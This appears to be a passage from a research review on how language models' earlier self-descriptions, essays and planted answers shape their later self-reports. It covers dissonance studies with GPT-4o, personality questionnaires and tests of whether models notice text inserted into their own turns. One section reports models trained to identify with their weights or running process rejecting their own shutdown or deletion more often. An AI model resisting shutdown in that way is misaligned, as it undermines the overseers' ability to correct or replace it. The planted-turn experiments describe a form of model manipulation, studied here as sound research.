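A more basic difference from factual answers is that a self-description can change what it describes. The extra 0.21 of confidence was a mistake because a city's latitude stays the same whatever a model has said about it. But if a model says that it prefers short answers, and that statement makes its next ten answers short, the description is accurate for the rest of the conversation. Comparing it with the model's behaviour in the same conversation would only confirm it, so the comparison has to be with a fresh session, where the model has not yet said anything about the length of its answers.

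## Attitudes after writing an essay

A model's opinion of a politician falls between a factual answer and a self-description, because it can't be checked against a correct answer and it partly describes the model. Researchers have tested whether writing an essay for one side changes the opinion a model then reports. They took the experimental design and much of the interpretation from two theories about people.

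### Dissonance, self-perception and free choice

Cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with each other or with something they have done. Changing an attitude can relieve the discomfort. Suppose a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favour of them. The student can't undo the essay, but can come to think that higher fees would not be so bad.

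Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same change without assuming any discomfort. It holds that people infer their own attitudes much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. The student remembers arguing for higher fees and concludes that they must have some sympathy for the idea.

A third explanation is that people who write such an essay have to think of good arguments for its position, and those arguments may persuade them. To distinguish this explanation from the other two, psychologists varied the reason for writing. In the earliest experiments they varied the size of the payment, as Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Later they varied how much choice people seemed to have, telling one group that writing the essay was voluntary and simply instructing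 the other to write it.

Students who choose to write the essay and students who are told to write it come up with similar arguments, so persuasion should affect both groups equally. But a student who was following an instruction has an excuse for the essay and should feel little dissonance. The essay is also poor evidence of what that student thinks, so self-perception should have less effect too. Psychologists therefore took any extra attitude change in the free-choice group as a sign that people were making their attitudes consistent with their behaviour.

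### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) used this design in two preregistered studies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a new chat with ChatGPT's memory turned off. In the prompt for the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it was free to choose a side, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other.

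The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They told GPT-4o to ignore the previous one and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point scales covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no rating could influence another. The groups differed only in the essay and the request for it.

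The researchers combined the four ratings into one score, measured in standard deviations. It averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, −1.03 after a hostile one and about 0 after the essay on statistics. The first two groups differ by a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group) of 3.78. Lehr and colleagues note that this is far larger than the effects psychologists find in people. Vaidis and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of human experiments with this design, which found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

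However, the values of *d* for humans and for the model are not comparable. In a human experiment, the spread in ratings comes from differences between people, whereas 50 chats are 50 samples from the same model and tend to be similar. In one pilot study, the model rated Putin's leadership style at exactly 2 in all 50 chats after a hostile essay that it had supposedly chosen to write. The average after a favourable essay was 5.26. With so little spread, this gap of about three points produced a *d* of 10.4.

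In another pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership at 5.1 after writing a favourable essay, 4.0 after the essay on statistics and 2.1 after a hostile one. The three-point gap between the favourable and hostile conditions is large for a seven-point scale. There is weaker evidence that the essays hardened the model's attitudes. In the first main study, ratings were slightly more uniform after favourable essays than in the control group (a standard deviation of 0.45 compared with 0.51), but less uniform after hostile ones (0.63). The researchers also did not challenge the ratings to see how easily they would change.

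### Adding an order to the design

The second study had 900 chats in six groups of 150. Three groups received the free-choice prompt again. In the other three, the prompt said that the model "must" write a particular kind of essay and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." Lehr and colleagues had initially thought it unlikely that removing the choice would make any difference.

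| Essay | Average score, ordered to write it | Average score, "free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between the two Putin essays | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The gap was about a third larger with free choice. Relative to the control essays, the increase was statistically significant in both directions. A direct comparison of the two groups that wrote hostile essays gave a weaker result (*d* = 0.25), which was not significant when the researchers used only the model's numerical answers, not its verbal ones.

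About three quarters of the larger gap also appeared when the model was following an order. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be what they call a context window effect, in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. They attribute the rest to something that functions like the human drive for consistency, and infer that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They do not claim that it is conscious or feels dissonance.

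Differences in essay quality explain little of the extra gap under free choice. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays for clarity, favourability and similar qualities. The ratings differed slightly between conditions, and adjusting for them reduced the extra gap only from 0.56 to 0.53. The hostile essays were slightly less hostile under free choice, which should have weakened their effect.

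The choice effect was less consistent in the pilot studies. It appeared in the first two, but only for hostile essays. The third was hard to interpret because ChatGPT's memory feature behaved differently in the two control groups. The fourth, which had 20 chats per group and used essays about Chinese leader Xi Jinping, found no clear effect.

In the fifth pilot, also about Xi, Lehr and colleagues added a step to strengthen the manipulation. After GPT-4o wrote the essay, they asked it to acknowledge, in no more than ten words, that it had or had not freely chosen to write it. The model therefore gave a short self-report in its own turn just before the rating. The choice effect was now clear, as ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.95 points with free choice and 1.03 without it.

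In the fourth pilot, which lacked this step, the gaps were 2.35 and 2.18. The main change was that an essay written to order had about half as much influence once the model had acknowledged that it had no choice. A freely chosen essay did not become more influential with the acknowledgement. If the drop is real, a few words about why the model wrote something can strongly affect how it answers next. But the groups were small, the researchers also slightly reworded the rating question, and the two pilots were separate experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result. The main studies did not include the acknowledgement.

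### The exchange in *PNAS*

*PNAS* published the research in May 2025 and a critical letter in August. In the letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) first object to treating context effects and an analogue of selfhood as competing explanations. They argue that everything a language model writes depends on its context, so an effect of apparent choice must be a context effect too, and the additional claim about a self needs justification. Small changes in wording or formatting often have large effects on what language models write, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the choice effect is any different.

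Their second objection is based on three repeats of the first Putin study. In each version, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. They used the ordinary chat interface, then OpenAI's interface for programmers, and finally a single block of text with labels showing who had written each part. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's position every time, whoever had written it.

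This is good evidence that a model can shift its ratings without having written the essay, but the essay could still have a larger effect when the model wrote it. Cummins and colleagues also argue that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. That is too strong as a general claim about language models, because in the attribution swap on factual answers, the effect of an earlier answer disappeared once the prompt credited it to another model.

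The two results are compatible because authorship can matter much more in the latitude experiment. A 600-word essay contains arguments and a tone that can influence a reader regardless of who wrote it, while a single letter marking an answer to a latitude question contains almost no information except that someone chose it.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human, saying they had described it as mimicking dissonance and had stated that this did not indicate sentience. They also presented new data that, in their view, invalidate the letter's evidence. The letter's experiments did not test the choice effect, because Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but not whether the model had a choice.

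### What the choice effect rules out

The choice effect counts against the simplest context explanation, that the ratings just follow the essay's tone. Essays with nearly the same tone led to different ratings, so something else in the conversation must have mattered.

The effect may not have been due to choice. The prompt that gave an order used the words "must" and "I insist" and asked for only one side. The free-choice prompt mentioned both sides, explained why one kind of essay would be more useful, and ended by asking for a case that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader". A model might respond to any of these differences. For example, it might give a more guarded rating if a user who insists on praise for Putin seems to have an agenda.

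The essays on the normal distribution are only a partial control for this. They show that insistent wording by itself had little effect on the ratings, but the user in those chats was insisting on an essay about statistics. A better test would use many wordings for each condition. It could also include a polite prompt that assigned the side by a coin toss, which would remove the choice without adding pressure.

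If choice did turn out to be what mattered, character inference (one of the five explanations for a commitment effect) would predict that result without any drive for consistency. A reader guessing the writer's opinion of Putin from the transcript would learn more from an essay whose side the writer had picked than from one whose side was assigned. A model predicting what this writer will say next should make the same distinction. This is close to Bem's theory, except that the model is inferring the opinion of a speaker in a text, and nothing in the data shows that it treats that speaker as itself.

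Dissonance theory explains the results less well. In people, it predicts a change in attitude after writing an essay that contradicts the writer's view, but gives no reason to expect one after an essay that agrees with it. GPT-4o may not have had a view to contradict, since its rating of Putin's overall leadership in the control groups of the first pilot was almost exactly 4, the midpoint of the scale. Yet in the main studies, favourable and hostile essays moved the ratings by similar amounts.

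### The choice effect in people

The human choice effect may also be unreliable, which is a further problem for the comparison with people. Vaidis and colleagues tested it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the experiment on a 1983 study by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect (a *d* of 2.40) with only ten people per group.

*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a replication in which most laboratories told students that a university committee was considering higher tuition fees. Some students had to write in favour of the increase, others could choose whether to, and a control group wrote about other topics the committee might consider. Students who argued for higher fees became less opposed to them than the control group, but those who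 had a choice did not differ significantly from those who had none.

One possible reason is that the students without a choice did not feel forced. On average, they rated their freedom at about the midpoint of the scale. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, who had worked on the replication, take this objection seriously but point to nine earlier studies that reported support for dissonance theory even though people in the low-choice group had felt even freer. They also show that most of the earlier experiments had fewer than 35 people per condition, compared with an average of 1,274 in the replication's analysis.

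Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the replication's data using how free participants said they had felt, regardless of group. Among people who wrote against their own views, only those who reported feeling very free shifted their attitudes towards the essay's position. This fits dissonance theory, but the finding is correlational and the analysis was not preregistered. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be less likely to change position. The reanalysis also found the opposite relationship between perceived freedom and attitude change among people who wrote the neutral essay, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

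This weakens the case for a humanlike self in GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues treated sensitivity to choice as a hallmark of human attitude change, so finding it in a model suggested a similar process. The January 2025 preprint of their paper cites the reanalysis as support for the human effect, but its main reference list omits the replication. If the replication is right, GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice matches textbook accounts of human behavior better than it matches the behavior of the students in those 39 laboratories. GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from the many written accounts of dissonance, though this is speculation. People and GPT-4o clearly share only the shift in attitude after writing an essay, with or without a choice, and the persuasive effect of the arguments could explain much of that shift.

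### Building the theories as procedures

Researchers can also study the two theories by writing each one out as steps for a language model to follow. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 2, which played participants in simulated versions of classic experiments. The "Festinger" agent lists its recent behaviour, attitudes and beliefs, and checks them for conflicts. If it finds an important conflict, it proposes three ways to resolve it, picks one and adds the resulting thought to its memory. The "Bem" agent instead answers questions about what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what a person like that would do. A third agent follows Elliot Aronson's version of dissonance theory, in which conflicts matter only if they threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent.

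In one experiment, each agent rated three consumer products from 1 to 8, chose one of two to take home, and then rated them all again. After a hard choice, between two products with similar initial ratings, the chosen product's rating rose by 1.18 points for the Festinger agent, 1.55 for the Aronson agent and 1.45 for the Bem agent. After an easy choice, the changes were 0.15, 0.29 and −0.5. Gemma 2 without any of these procedures changed its rating by 0.20 after a hard choice, with a standard error of 0.14, and by 0.02 after an easy one.

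These simulations can't show that either theory describes what language models normally do, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the agents and the simulated experiments until they reproduced the known human results. They also told the Festinger agent in its instructions that people tend to rationalize what they have already done. But the simulations do illustrate why ratings alone are a poor way to choose between the theories, since procedures with different steps produced much the same preference for the chosen product. The small change in the plain model is harder to interpret because Gemma 2 was playing a fictional person described in the third person, and may have treated the choice as that character's and not its own.

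## Personality questionnaires and written self-descriptions

Every item on a personality questionnaire is about the respondent, whereas GPT-4o's rating of Putin is partly a judgement of Putin. The items also come in a series, so a questionnaire can show whether a model's first answers about itself affect its later ones. Researchers have mostly avoided this question by presenting each item in a fresh session.

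### The same questionnaire with and without a history

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models two versions of a questionnaire with 120 short statements covering the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In one version, each prompt contained a single statement. In the other, it also contained all the earlier statements and the model's answers to them. For each statement, such as "You love to daydream", the model picked one of five options, from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate". The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5, reversing the scale for statements that count against a trait, as a dislike of poetry counts against openness.

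To measure consistency, the researchers ran the questionnaire three times, changing something that should not affect the answers, such as the order of the options. They counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. The effect of the history varied, as the results for two of the models show.

| What changed between runs | GPT-4-Turbo, items alone | GPT-4-Turbo, history visible | Llama-3.1-8B, items alone | Llama-3.1-8B, history visible |
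|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 45.0% | 90.8% | 8.3% | 25.8% |
| Wording of the options | 69.2% | 92.5% | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Wording of the statements | 54.2% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 50.8% |
| Temperature (randomness in drawing tokens) | 70.8% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 24.2% |
| Wording of the instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 16.7% |

Across seven models and five kinds of change, a visible history raised agreement in 26 of 35 comparisons, lowered it in eight and made no difference in one. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that the exceptions tend to be small models that learn poorly from context. Llama-3.1-8B fits that description, but agreement also fell for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, from 62% to 37%, when the wording of the options changed. When the instructions changed, agreement fell for GPT-4-Turbo and rose from 13% to 77% for Llama-3.3-70B.

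The history had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-R1, the one large reasoning model they tried, whose agreement fell from 64% to 14% when it could see its earlier answers. According to the researchers, the runs diverged because the model's reasoning varied between looking for a pattern the user might expect, aiming for consistency and following the majority of its earlier answers. They left the model out of their main results. Since reasoning models are now common, this result may be a better guide to current systems than the average of the other seven models.

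GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had some of the largest gains in agreement, but their trait profiles also shifted the most from those in fresh sessions. Some of that shift may not be a commitment effect, because the history contained the earlier questions as well as the answers, and reading 60 statements about personality might change the next answer by itself.

The rise in agreement between separate runs is also a little surprising, because in the two-character calculation a visible history makes answers agree more within a conversation but not between conversations. One likely reason is that Sandhan and colleagues kept the items in the same order and, except in the temperature test, set the temperature to 0, so that the program took the model's most likely answer each time. A slight preference on the first few items would then produce the same early answers in most runs, and the later answers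 would follow from them. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4-Turbo's agreement also rose in the temperature test.

If the first items matter this much, reordering the items should change the profile. The researchers tried a random order, one grouped by trait and one that rotated through the traits. The two GPT models' profiles stayed much the same, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when items on the same trait were grouped. For these two models, the early answers, or at least the early questions, probably influenced the later answers.

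Sandhan and colleagues tested which profile is right using 32 fictional characters, from *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory* among others, whose personalities people had already rated. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played each character and filled in a shorter questionnaire. With the history visible, the average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 8.21 for random answers. The gain is small, and it was measured on characters with an independent description to check against, which doesn't exist for the model's own personality.

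### A history of neutral answers

Sandhan and colleagues also replaced every earlier answer in the history with option (C), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", and asked the next item. The models had originally chosen (C) only two or three times in 120 items. After the change, the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times (the paper gives no unit, so this could be a percentage), and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. The researchers conclude that the GPT models still relied partly on an intrinsic personality, while the other two answered purely from the history.

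The result shows that planted answers can change later ones, but the models may only have been repeating a letter. Every planted answer was (C), the neutral option, so the attention heads that complete repeated patterns would make another (C) more likely regardless of the statement. A model that took the content into account could give the same answers, because someone who is neutral about 60 statements will probably be neutral about the next. A researcher could test which explanation is right by changing the letter for the neutral option from one item to the next.

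Part of the gain in agreement might also come from models copying the letters of their earlier answers. When the researchers reordered the options, each letter moved with its text, so "A" meant the same thing in every run. A model that chose "A" early and kept repeating it would get identical scores in all three runs.

Another test checked for this kind of problem using pairs of statements. The models were usually consistent on similar pairs, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but often failed to give opposite answers to opposite pairs, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". Repeating the same answer would produce this pattern. However, the paper defines its scores with the scoring of negative statements already reversed. If the researchers used those scores here, a coherent respondent would score the same on both statements of an opposite pair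 and fail the test.

Repeating an earlier answer can produce shifts much like those in human polls. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Clinton got 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore got 68% when first and 60% when second. If respondents had repeated their first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answered the second question afresh, Clinton would have got 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50, or about 57%, in second place, and Gore 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68, or about 61%. These figures nearly match the real ones, but the respondents were not answering this way. Their two answers would then have differed 30% of the time, and they differed only about 22% of the time.

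Kang then asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, pairs of yes-or-no questions, keeping its first answer in the conversation. Switching which label stood for "yes" changed several of the results. Kang therefore recommends balancing the labels before drawing conclusions about how a model forms its answers.

The models in *CAPE* are also old, and some changed their answers unusually easily. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice on 78% of its items when the two options swapped places. Such a model has few stable answers for a planted letter to change, though somewhat newer models may have more. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a personality questionnaire five times to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, and found that the scores hardly varied under neutral conditions.

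But newer models still copy some patterns. Babu and colleagues showed three of them 30 examples of a model's choices, always listing the chosen option first. On new questions, they then picked the first option 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%. When the researchers randomised the order in the examples, the figure fell to about 51%. A researcher who missed the ordering pattern could easily have mistaken the change for an effect of the preferences in the examples.

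### Giving a questionnaire twice

Another way to look for hardening is to repeat a questionnaire later in the same conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and completed a standard questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms. Their answers were very consistent across 50 separate conversations, with identical scores every time for 30% of item-condition combinations. But when the models completed the questionnaire again after a neutral exchange, scores rose in four of the five models. If the first answers were still in the context, they did not prevent this rise.

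*Stable Personas* (2026) had models with an assigned persona rate themselves at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, and their average scores changed by no more than 1.6 points. Over the same period, observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt. The models thus described themselves much as before while showing less of the persona in their writing. Their earlier answers might have kept the self-reports steady, but the assigned persona could have done so on its own.

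### Reading one's own description

Questionnaire answers are brief. A few hundred words about the model's values might be expected to have a stronger influence on what it chooses next, and Babu and colleagues tested this with ten models from nine developers. (A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's description of itself could similarly reproduce its choices.)

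The researchers showed the model 110 pairs of short options and asked which it preferred. In one pair, the options were a rounded figure for a headline and the exact figure with its decimals. In another, they were a nation that puts its own poorest citizens first and one that sends aid wherever the need is greatest. Nineteen pairs were about the model itself. The researchers asked about each pair four times, twice with the options in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

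They compared two such sets of choices with a measure called *fidelity*:

F = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the items

The divergence is 0 when the model chooses each option equally often in both sets, and 1 when it always chooses one option in the first set and always the other in the second. Suppose a model always chose the exact figure in the first set. The item scores 1 if the model always chooses that figure in the second set too, about 0.69 if it does so half the time, and 0 if it never does.

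Each model first answered the 110 pairs under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, usually to give instructions. In a separate session, the model described its values, preferences and personality in writing. The researchers then gave the model the same pairs in fresh sessions, with that description as the system prompt. The average results for the ten models, with texts of about 500 words, are below.

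| System prompt | Fidelity to the model's usual choices |
|---|---|
| The usual prompt, with new samples | 0.979 |
| None | 0.960 |
| Unrelated prose about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| Unrelated prose about everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| The model's own self-description | 0.918 |

The first figure is below 1 because the answers vary at random. The further drop to 0.918 is roughly equivalent to completely reversing seven of the 110 choices, or turning 22 firm choices into coin tosses. Much of this drop is not due to self-description, since unrelated prose also lowered fidelity. The model's own description lowered fidelity by another 0.025 to 0.036, and one model, grok-4.3, accounts for about a third of the 0.036. Descriptions of about 100 words had no clearly different effect from unrelated prose.

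After reading its own description, the average model moved away from its usual choices, and further than it did after reading about ocean currents. On the simplest view of hardening, its choices should have stayed the same or become firmer, because they should fit the description, and the description is supposed to be of that model.

This is not quite decisive, because fidelity falls whether a preference weakens or strengthens. For example, if a model used to choose an option three times in four and now always chooses it, the item scores 0.86. But if the descriptions exaggerated each author's real tendencies, they should also have moved other models' choices closer to the author's. Instead, other models' average fidelity to the author fell from 0.892 under the usual prompt to 0.875 after they read the author's description. The description left the reader significantly further from the author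 in ten of 20 pairings and closer in one.

Most of the change therefore seems to be a response to reading any self-description. The descriptions may have contained little that was specific to the particular model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models describe their own behaviour, they mostly describe AI assistants in general. A paragraph about being helpful and honest, for example, gives a model no reason to prefer an exact figure to a rounded one.

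More specific descriptions worked much better. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words, one of which told the model to be cautious and to favour human oversight. Three models answered the questions and wrote descriptions of themselves while following each policy. When a fresh session of the same model received the description but not the policy, its choices matched those made under the policy with a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.64 to 0.84 under the usual prompt. So a self-description can produce matching choices if it is specific enough to imply them, as the coherence explanation predicts.

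The descriptions also had a more direct effect, which the fidelity scores miss because they count only usable answers. After reading its own 500-word description, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 244 of 440 questions and declined to choose on the rest. Gemma 4 31B gave 163 usable answers after reading a description it had written for another AI system to use, which included an instruction to say that it had no preferences. In Gemma's case at least, the description shaped the later self-reports, because the model mostly declined to state any preferences after reading that instruction.

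The description was in the system prompt, not in the model's own turn, so none of this is strictly a commitment effect. A model may treat a system prompt as an instruction about how to behave, whereas text in its own turn is something it has apparently already said. The attribution swap on factual answers suggests that results for one position may not hold for the other. Babu and colleagues also tried placing the descriptions in the user's message, but not in the assistant's. They note that they did not test long conversations in which statements about the model accumulate.

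### Reading a self-description and being trained on one

A self-description in a model's context does not carry over to a new session, but training on one can have a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights. Two studies from October 2026 trained models on first-person statements and then tested them in conversations without those statements.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on 1,200 short exchanges about what "I" refers to. Separate versions of each model learned to identify with its weights, the process currently running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The researchers filtered the exchanges to remove any preference, intention or value judgement. For example, a training answer could say that the model would end if its weights no longer existed, but not that this would be bad.

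The researchers then described a proposal to end one of these things, such as deleting every copy of the weights, and asked the model whether it approved. Each version was more likely than the original model to reject the proposal that would end what it identified with. The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for goals to 52 for the running process. In most other combinations of version and proposal, the models became less likely to object, so the training had not made them more protective of themselves in general.

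The version that identified with its weights approved its own shutdown in 74% of answers when an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the original models. When the replacement was unrelated, it approved in 18% of answers, compared with 58% for the original models. Its choices followed from what it had learned about itself, even though no training example included it making such a choice. The evidence comes only from forced choices in imaginary scenarios, with one training run per version.

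The other study, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), started from reactions rather than definitions. The researchers trained ten models on about 340 brief replies to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of replies expressed one of six beliefs, for instance that the speaker was worthless or incapable, but very few replies named the belief. The models then chose among six possible replies to new situations. Some of the questions were about topics the training had not covered, including coping, memory and the causes of events. On those questions, the models chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. Under system prompts not used in training, 44% to 88% of the effect remained.

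The models' behaviour also changed. On factual questions that both kinds of model could answer correctly, those with the "incapable" belief answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those with the "capable" belief. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two did about equally well. A model with the "incapable" belief could therefore truthfully report that it often declines to answer, but if it said it was incapable, that report would predict its behaviour while misdescribing its ability.

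Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the attribution swap in training, presenting the same sentences either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of a person called Sam. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift towards the trained belief was 22.0 points for the model's own replies and 16.5 for Sam's thoughts, and two other models showed a similar gap. The larger shift apparently came from the model producing the sentences as its replies rather than from first-person grammar, because the shift was only 13.8 points when the sentences appeared as first-person entries in the model's own thought record. Even so, most of the effect remained when the sentences were presented as Sam's thoughts.

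Wu and colleagues found that putting a belief in the prompt, without any training, shifted models' choices almost as much as training did. The shift was 6.7 to 21.4 points with the most effective wording for each model. Prompting also reproduced most of the effects on behaviour they checked, but its effect seemed to depend more on wording. After they adjusted for how similar each reply was to the description in the prompt, the specific shift towards the stated belief almost disappeared, whereas in trained models it remained after a similar adjustment.

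Fresh sessions do not remove what developers trained a model to say about itself, which complicates their use. If a model says it is cautious in every new conversation, the claim may have begun as a line in its training data, and that training may even have made it true.

### How much direct evidence there is

Very few experiments have changed a model's statements about itself in its own earlier turns and then measured how it describes itself next. The best is probably the persona study by Bigelow and colleagues, though it used small models and long, uniform histories of planted answers.

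The neutral-answer test in *CAPE* also qualifies, but it reports results for only four old models and does not separate content from a repeated letter. The short acknowledgement of choice in one pilot study of GPT-4o's essays comes close, but the rating that followed was of Xi Jinping, not of the model. (Other researchers have planted preferences in a model's turn to see whether it recognises them as its own, which is a different question.)

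The most relevant experiment for ordinary chats would be a simpler one that places a single self-description in the model's own turn, such as "I am a cautious decision-maker", reverses it in an otherwise identical conversation, and compares the model's answers to different questions about itself. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though the literature is scattered and such a study could be easy to miss. The idea that an early self-description makes later ones more likely to agree with it in ordinary conversation is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from studies of factual answers, essays and long planted conversation histories. The size of the effect is unknown.

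## Planted statements and whether models recognise them

To test for a commitment effect, a researcher can plant a statement, choosing the model's earlier answer and reversing it while keeping everything else the same. If the researcher instead compares conversations in which the model happened to call itself cautious with ones in which it did not, whatever led to the first answer, such as an earlier remark by the user, may also have led to the later ones. And if the model calls itself cautious every time, there is nothing to compare.

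The drawback of planting a statement is that the model did not write it. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its earlier factual answer made Gemma reluctant to change it, but this effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. If a model can tell from the text alone that it did not write a statement in its own turn, a planted self-description may influence it less than one it wrote itself.

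### Indie games or blockbusters?

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice preferences planted in their turns. The researchers chose harmless subjects because a model might reject planted text on a charged topic for its content, without recognising that it had not written the text. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 either/or questions about everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates.

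To find out what each model would normally answer, the researchers asked it seven paraphrases of every question and kept a question only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Eight models had enough questions left to be useful, from 346 for DeepSeek V3 to 673 for Gemini 3 Flash. Even Gemini 3 Flash had a stable preference on only 44% of the original questions.

In the version closest to an ordinary chat, the researchers planted a complete earlier reply. The user asks whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and a reply of a few sentences, presented as the model's, argues for the option the model normally rejects. The user then asks for "one final answer". In two other versions, they planted the first 15 to 30 words of the reply, or the start of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue mid-sentence. In the main tests, the tested model had written the planted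 text itself, under instructions to argue for the option it normally rejects.

After the model answered, it was told that someone might have inserted text into its turns. It was asked to reply immediately with "me" if it had written everything, or "not me" if it hadn't. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are below.

| Position of the planted text | Returned to its usual preference | Answered "not me" | Returned, but answered "me" | Kept the planted preference, but answered "not me" |
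|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 49% | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Opening of the reply | 19% | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier turn | 33% | 9% | 28% | 4% |

The 19% and 33% follow from the other figures in their rows. Claude Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" when all the text was its own.

When given an invented earlier turn in which it stated a preference, the model kept that preference about two times in three, although it had chosen the other option all seven times when asked normally. Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in recognition, but their result is also a large commitment effect on a self-report. As with the latitude questions, though, the model was only answering the same question again.

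The other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "not me" for 89% of planted reasoning and 66% of planted openings, and mostly returned to its usual preference. Claude Haiku 4.5, like Opus, more often returned to its usual preference without recognising the planted text than recognised the text without returning. Gemini 3 Flash returned to its usual preference in 30% of cases when the planted text was in its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never answered "not me" and usually kept the planted preference. The models are only loosely comparable because each had its own set of stable preferences.

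### Returning without recognising

Models that recognised planted text more often were not much more likely to return to their usual preference. Across models, positions and directions of the planted text, the correlation between the rates of recognition and return was 0.08. This gives little support to the idea that a model returns because it realises the planted preference is not its own.

That figure compares averages, so returning and answering "not me" could still be linked within individual conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, they were somewhat linked when the planted text was in its reasoning. The model had returned in about two thirds of the cases where it answered "not me", and in under two fifths of the others. With planted openings, there was almost no difference.

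Even when a model both recognises a planted statement and returns to its original answer, the recognition may not have caused the return. The researchers asked about authorship only after the model had given its final answer, and a change of answer is itself a clue that someone altered the transcript. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it judged invented earlier turns not to be its own, half of the explanations mentioned a contradiction between its answers.

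In one of two further comparisons that help separate the causes, the planted text argued either for or against the model's usual preference. Depending on the model, the odds that it would abandon the planted position were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text argued against its usual preference. Part of this difference is built into the design, because to abandon a planted position that matched its usual preference, the model would have to choose an option it had rejected seven times.

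In the other comparison, a different model rephrased the planted text while keeping its arguments. This multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but had little consistent effect on whether models returned to their usual preference. For these three models, a mismatch in style mainly affected recognition, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected the final answer. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, rephrasing had no detectable effect on recognition, but a mismatch in preference multiplied the odds of "not me" by 3.7.

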